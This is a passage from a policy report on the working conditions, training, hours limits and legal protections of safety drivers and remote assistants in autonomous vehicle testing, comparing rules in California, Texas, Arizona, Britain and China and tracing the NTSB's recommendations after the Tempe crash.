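A simple calculation shows which faults a company would be most likely to miss. Suppose each driver who encounters a fault has a 50% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If discouragement cuts that chance to 10%, the risk that nobody reports the fault changes as follows:

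| Drivers who encounter the fault | Nobody reports it, at 50% each | Nobody reports it, at 10% each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 73% |
| 20 | Almost 0% | 12% |

The company will usually still learn of common faults, but it will probably miss rare ones. The loss could be greater, because drivers talk to each other and may all decide that reporting is pointless. Automatic logs reduce the problem by recording takeovers, but they're less useful when a car behaves strangely and no one intervenes.

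When drivers give up reporting a fault, managers may mistake the drop in complaints for progress and give the fault lower priority or conclude that the car needs less supervision. Companies could check for this by comparing drivers' voluntary notes with takeovers on the same routes. If notes fall sharply while takeovers stay level, the software probably has not improved as much as the drop in notes suggests.

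The Uber and Cruise cases do not show how large this effect is, because neither company has published how many reports its drivers made or how many received a reply. Drivers who have stopped reporting would still have good reasons to prevent a crash, but they would have less reason to study the small oddities that might help engineers prevent later crashes.

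## Rules on hours, training and reporting for test operators

Safety drivers whose employer ignores them can complain to a regulator, but most regulators have few rules about the job. California sets detailed requirements for who may supervise a test car but does not limit their hours. Arizona and Texas require much less, Britain relies mainly on guidance, and China combines national rules with local approval.

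The UK column below follows the Department for Transport's *Code of Practice* (2023). Some details may have changed, because an amendment of June 24, 2026, was meant to "simplify and clarify safety driver requirements", according to the department's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019), a page it keeps up to date.

| | California | Arizona and Texas | United Kingdom | China |
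|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Lessons on the system and its limits, time behind the wheel, and defensive driving | No set course | The company should train drivers continuously and ensure they are competent | The company trains drivers, who need three years' driving experience |
| Maximum hours | None for cars; truck limits for heavy vehicles | None for cars; truck limits for heavy vehicles | No fixed limit; the company should consider setting one | No special limit; ordinary labor law applies |
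| Breaks | Ordinary labor law: a 30-minute meal break and 10 minutes' rest per four hours | No state rule for adults in cars | No fixed interval in the code; ordinary labor law gives 20 minutes in a shift of over six hours | 20 minutes after four hours of driving, as for any motorist |
| Crew | One test driver | One driver, or none if the car can drive itself | One, in or outside the vehicle; the company should consider a second | One safety driver |
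| Attention monitoring | No camera required | No rule | The company should monitor drivers' awareness and record distraction | The car must record video of the driver |
| Who checks | The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Mostly the company | Mostly the company; it needs no permit | Local authorities approve tests |

In *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the California DMV calls its rules the most comprehensive in the nation. They require a test driver to have held a license for three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault crash that injured anyone. A conviction for driving under the influence disqualifies an applicant for ten years.

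The rules also require test drivers to know the technology's limitations. A company that gives its drivers a new software version without explaining the software's weaknesses, as drivers in China described, would struggle to meet that standard. But the California DMV does not specifically require a briefing for each version. The company sends the department an outline of its training course and certifies for itself that each driver is competent.

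The department can suspend testing immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. It can also shrink a company's fleet, cut its operating hours or require a test driver in the car. These powers are much less useful against tiredness if nobody has to tell the department how long drivers work.

California has not fully resolved who is to blame when the software breaks a traffic law. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice to the company for a violation in autonomous mode. But test drivers must still obey traffic law whether or not the automation is on, except when safety requires otherwise. A company therefore cannot use a test objective to justify letting a car run a red light, and a driver who is told to allow it and does so could still be held responsible.

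Arizona's 2021 law requires a licensed person who can take over if the automated driving system needs one. Texas has allowed cars to drive themselves without anyone on board since 2017, and a 2025 law added a state authorization for commercial driverless services. Neither state created a training course or a limit on hours for people who supervise test cars.

Britain's code addresses fatigue more directly. Companies should have "robust procedures" to keep drivers alert, which could include limits on daily hours and the length of each trial period. The code also recommends considering a backup driver, partly to prevent exhaustion. Most of this is advice, but the Department for Transport warns that failing to follow the code may count against a company in court.

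China's four-hour rule is a low standard for this job. The drivers Chu and colleagues interviewed usually stopped after an hour or less, so their employers were giving them breaks much more often than the law required.

### What California will learn about hard braking

California's new reporting rules could help drivers who complain about being thrown around by test cars. A company must report when its software brakes harder than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 meters per second (6.7 mph). The report must state what kind of object the software was braking for, or that the software recognized none.

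This should give the state its first standardized data on false alarms. If one company's cars often brake for no recognized object, the California DMV can ask why before a rear-end collision happens.

The rule applies only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, so it excludes hard stops on slower city streets, where robotaxis do much of their driving. It also does not require reporting whether a stop hurt the safety driver. Matching these reports to injury records would show which hard stops are dangerous for the people in the car.

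Every month, companies must report takeovers that follow a malfunction, and they cannot leave one out on the grounds that a simulation suggests nothing bad would have happened without it. The report must explain the cause in plain language, but it does not have to include the driver's account.

### Voluntary standards

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's code is the most specific about both fatigue and feedback. It includes breaks every two hours, a driver monitoring system and debriefs after each trip. SAE International's J3018 covers many of the same topics for prototype vehicles.

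PAS 1884 is a free document from BSI, the British standards body. BSI's *Safety operators in automated vehicle testing and trialling* describes it as guidance on the responsibilities, competence and training of safety drivers, including people who supervise a vehicle from outside while keeping it in sight. It therefore covers drivers' ability to do the job more than shift length or who should respond to fault reports.

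BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026) introduces PAS 1881:2026, a companion standard more relevant to management. It sets requirements for a safety case, a reasoned argument backed by evidence that a test is safe, and also covers the safety management system behind that argument. The standard applies when a safety driver continuously monitors the vehicle from inside it.

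Nobody enforces these standards directly. A company can adopt the two-hour break and leave out the driver monitoring system, or ignore both. But the standards can acquire some force if a developer writes them into its contract with a staffing company, or if a court uses them to judge whether an employer was careless.

California now requires companies to submit a safety case that follows "relevant standards and best practices" and explains how feedback reaches every part of the safety management system. The department could reasonably ask a company why its drivers get fewer breaks than the industry's own code recommends, but it is uncertain whether it will, because the rules do not name that code.

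### Why truck drivers have limits and robotaxi drivers do not

Federal limits on driving hours apply to commercial motor vehicles, mainly trucks weighing at least 10,001 pounds and larger passenger vehicles. A robotaxi is too light and has too few seats to qualify. Regulators wrote the limits out of concern about tired drivers of heavy vehicles on long trips, well before anyone was employed to supervise driving software.

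Under federal rules, after ten hours off duty, a truck driver may drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour period. The driver must take a 30-minute break after eight hours of driving and may not drive after 60 hours on duty in seven days, or 70 in eight. California applies these federal limits to people who test heavy automated trucks between states, and its own limits to those who stay within California. The California DMV also requires these drivers to join a drug and alcohol testing program.

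A person testing a robotaxi in Texas has no such limit, even though the car may spend the whole shift among pedestrians. Trucks are more worrying because they are heavier, but that does not justify having no limit for cars.

Extending the truck rules to robotaxis would protect drivers from the longest days and help protect their sleep, but it would do little to keep them attentive. The rules allow eight hours without a break, four times the interval in the industry's voluntary code. In the simulator experiments, people were missing more hazards after ten minutes.

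The dispute over automated trucks is about whether a person's hours should count as driving time while the software drives. Federal rules define driving time as all time at the controls of a commercial vehicle in operation. By that definition, a safety driver in the driver's seat is driving even if they never touch the wheel. In 2019, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which writes these rules, asked whether to change them for automated trucks.

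The case for changing the hours rules is strongest if the truck needs no supervision. Someone sleeping in the cab while the truck drives itself is resting, and the truck could travel much farther in a day if those hours did not count toward the limit. A company testing trucks would also save money. California requires 500,000 supervised miles before a heavy truck can test without a driver, which is about 10,000 hours at 50 mph. At 11 hours a day, that is at least 909 days of work for one driver.

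The case against counting a supervising hour for less than an ordinary one is that supervising is also work, and people get worse at it over time. In its comments on federal plans for automated trucks, the NTSB said that crashes involving partly automated vehicles had shown how critical human monitoring is, and that the industry must find an effective remedy for automation complacency. Greenlee, Delucia and Newton found that attention declines faster during automated driving than during manual driving.

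The two sides are partly talking about different people. A reasonable rule would count the hours of anyone who must pay attention to keep the truck safe, and exempt anyone who can sleep without increasing the risk. The hours of a safety driver in a test truck would clearly count.

### What happened to the NTSB's six recommendations

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB made six recommendations to four organizations. Two mention the attention of the person in the driver's seat, and a third repeats one of those two for other states.

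| Recommendation | Addressed to | Request | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Require companies to submit a safety self-assessment before testing | Open |
| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate those reports, including how companies monitor operators' engagement | Open |
| H-19-49 | Arizona | Require an application with a plan for crashes and inattentive operators | No closing date listed |
| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have experts evaluate applications before granting a permit | No closing date listed |
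| H-19-51 | American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt both measures | Closed December 15, 2020 |
| H-19-52 | Uber | Finish its safety management system | Closed April 26, 2024 |

The closing dates come from the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, and NHTSA lists the two recommendations addressed to it as open. The NTSB also closes recommendations that no longer apply, so an organization with a closed recommendation did not necessarily do what the board asked. Uber had sold its self-driving unit to another developer by the time the NTSB closed the last recommendation.

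The federal recommendations mattered most because they would have covered every state. NHTSA (2020) declined to require the reports, arguing that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate this information for safety. It said voluntary disclosure was the best and quickest way to improve transparency and safety, and promised to reconsider when there was more agreement.

That argument is fair for software, since experts still disagree about how much testing proves a system safe, but it is much weaker for safety drivers. The industry's own consortium had already published recommended practices for test drivers in 2019, so NHTSA could have asked companies whether they followed them without first deciding how to grade an automated driving system.

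According to the NTSB, NHTSA does not evaluate the voluntary reports, and many of them lack meaningful safety or technical information. NHTSA's letter lists safety elements such as cybersecurity and crashworthiness, but not test drivers' hours or fatigue.

California comes closest to what the NTSB wanted from the states. It requires an application, a training outline and a safety case, and it may consult outside experts. But its rules do not specifically require a company to explain how it will deal with an inattentive test driver, which was the problem in Tempe.

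### What drivers can do when they complain

The legal protections available to American safety drivers depend on their employer, their state and the weight of the vehicle.

A driver hurt by hard braking can ask OSHA or a state workplace safety agency to inspect. No standard limits how hard a test car may brake, so the agency would probably have to rely on the employer's general duty to protect workers from recognized serious hazards. The injury records at Zoox and Transdev could help show that the companies knew about the hazard.

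Federal law also forbids employers from punishing workers who raise safety concerns, but a worker has only 30 days to file a retaliation complaint with OSHA. A separate law gives truck drivers 180 days and protects them if they refuse to drive because they are too tired to do so safely. Robotaxi drivers need the right to refuse at least as much, because several safeguards at Waymo depend on drivers admitting they are sleepy.

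Another federal law protects employees of vehicle manufacturers, parts suppliers and dealers who report safety defects. It clearly covers Tesla employees, but its coverage of a Transdev employee in a Waymo car is less clear, because Transdev provides drivers and does not build the vehicle. Outsourcing may therefore weaken legal protection for the people most likely to notice a fault.

A safety driver who reports a suspected legal violation could have much less protection under state law in Texas than in California. California protects employees who report suspected violations to the government or to a manager. Texas has no comparable general law for private-sector employees, although an employer there cannot fire someone solely for refusing to commit a crime.

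California employers who fail to provide a meal break also owe the driver an extra hour's pay for that day, and a missed rest break can add another hour. At the $28 an hour that Transdev advertised in West Los Angeles, a driver who missed both kinds of break every day would be owed an extra $280 for a five-day week. These claims are relatively practical because drivers can use time records and vehicle logs to show when they stopped, and they don't have to prove that a missed break caused a crash.

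The National Labor Relations Act also protects most private-sector employees who jointly raise concerns about working conditions, even if they have no union. It generally protects discussions like the one Cruise drivers had on Slack in 2020 about their return to work, although it does not guarantee employees the use of a company's messaging system. The act excludes supervisors, so it would probably not protect Javier Medrano, who managed Tesla's operators in Houston.

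A union could negotiate for shorter shifts, paid rest and a second person in the car. But a union of a contractor's drivers would normally bargain with the contractor, while the developer controls how the software behaves and may also set the crew size. Transdev, for example, could agree to pay for more breaks but could not fix how Waymo's cars brake.

In the publicly known disputes, drivers' complaints have rarely led to a legal test of working conditions. Waymo's drivers took their objections about smoke and infection to a reporter. Medrano has gone to court, but he is a former manager and his case is mainly about his own dismissal. A wage claim or safety complaint by drivers could establish much more about what employers owe them.

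### Remote assistance staff

When a company removes the safety driver, some of the responsibility moves to people in an office. California distinguishes between remote drivers, who steer, brake or accelerate a vehicle from elsewhere, and remote assistants, who give it information or a new goal while the software keeps driving.

| California rule | Test driver in the car | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
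|---|---|---|---|
| Driving record | Three years with a license and a good record | Same | A valid license |
| Training | Course on the system, with time behind the wheel | Certification for each type of task | Certification for each type of request |
| Fatigue | No separate plan required | The company must assess the risk and explain how it will reduce it | No rule |
| Hours, cars | No limit | No limit | No limit |
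| Hours, heavy trucks | Truck limits | Truck limits | No limit |

The California DMV requires a fatigue assessment for remote drivers but, oddly, not for safety drivers who monitor the car from the driver's seat, even on night shifts. Waymo's fatigue framework shows that companies can write a fatigue plan for safety drivers too.

The exemption for remote assistants is easier to defend, because they usually respond to requests for guidance from a car that can stop on its own. But a tired assistant can give bad guidance. Some remote staff at Tesla may also take direct control of a car as a last resort, and while doing so they would count as remote drivers under California's definition.

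Britain's code applies the same expectations about alertness to safety operators inside and outside the vehicle, but it covers only trials with a safety driver or operator. A separate pilot scheme now lets companies carry passengers without one. *The new GB self-driving pilot scheme and automated passenger service pilot guidance*, an article by the law firm Burges Salmon, describes the scheme as the country's first legal route for doing so.

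Waymo told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that some of its remote assistants work in the Philippines. It later told Senator Ed Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time, across the Philippines and the United States, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one assistant for about every 43 cars. China's 2023 trial guidelines require at least one remote safety worker for every three driverless taxis.

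The ratios are not directly comparable, because the jobs may differ and Waymo's staff mostly wait for help requests from cars. Their workload depends on how often requests arrive. If each of 3,000 cars sent one request an hour and each request took a minute, 70 people would each be busy for about 43 minutes of the hour. If requests doubled, the company would need at least 100 people to keep up.

Requests to remote assistants can rise suddenly. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars sent requests for confirmation before crossing intersections where the traffic lights had failed. Waymo said the resulting backlog delayed some responses and added to congestion. California now requires companies to explain how they set the number of assistants available. Since July 2026, companies testing driverless cars have also had to certify that staff will answer emergency officials'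 calls within 30 seconds.

Those rules make a stranded car less likely to wait for help, but a company could meet them by giving the same people longer shifts. Waymo's staffing figures do not show how long its assistants work or how often they get a break. Assistants in the Philippines also cannot rely on OSHA or American labor law if they complain about their hours, even when the car they are helping is in San Francisco.
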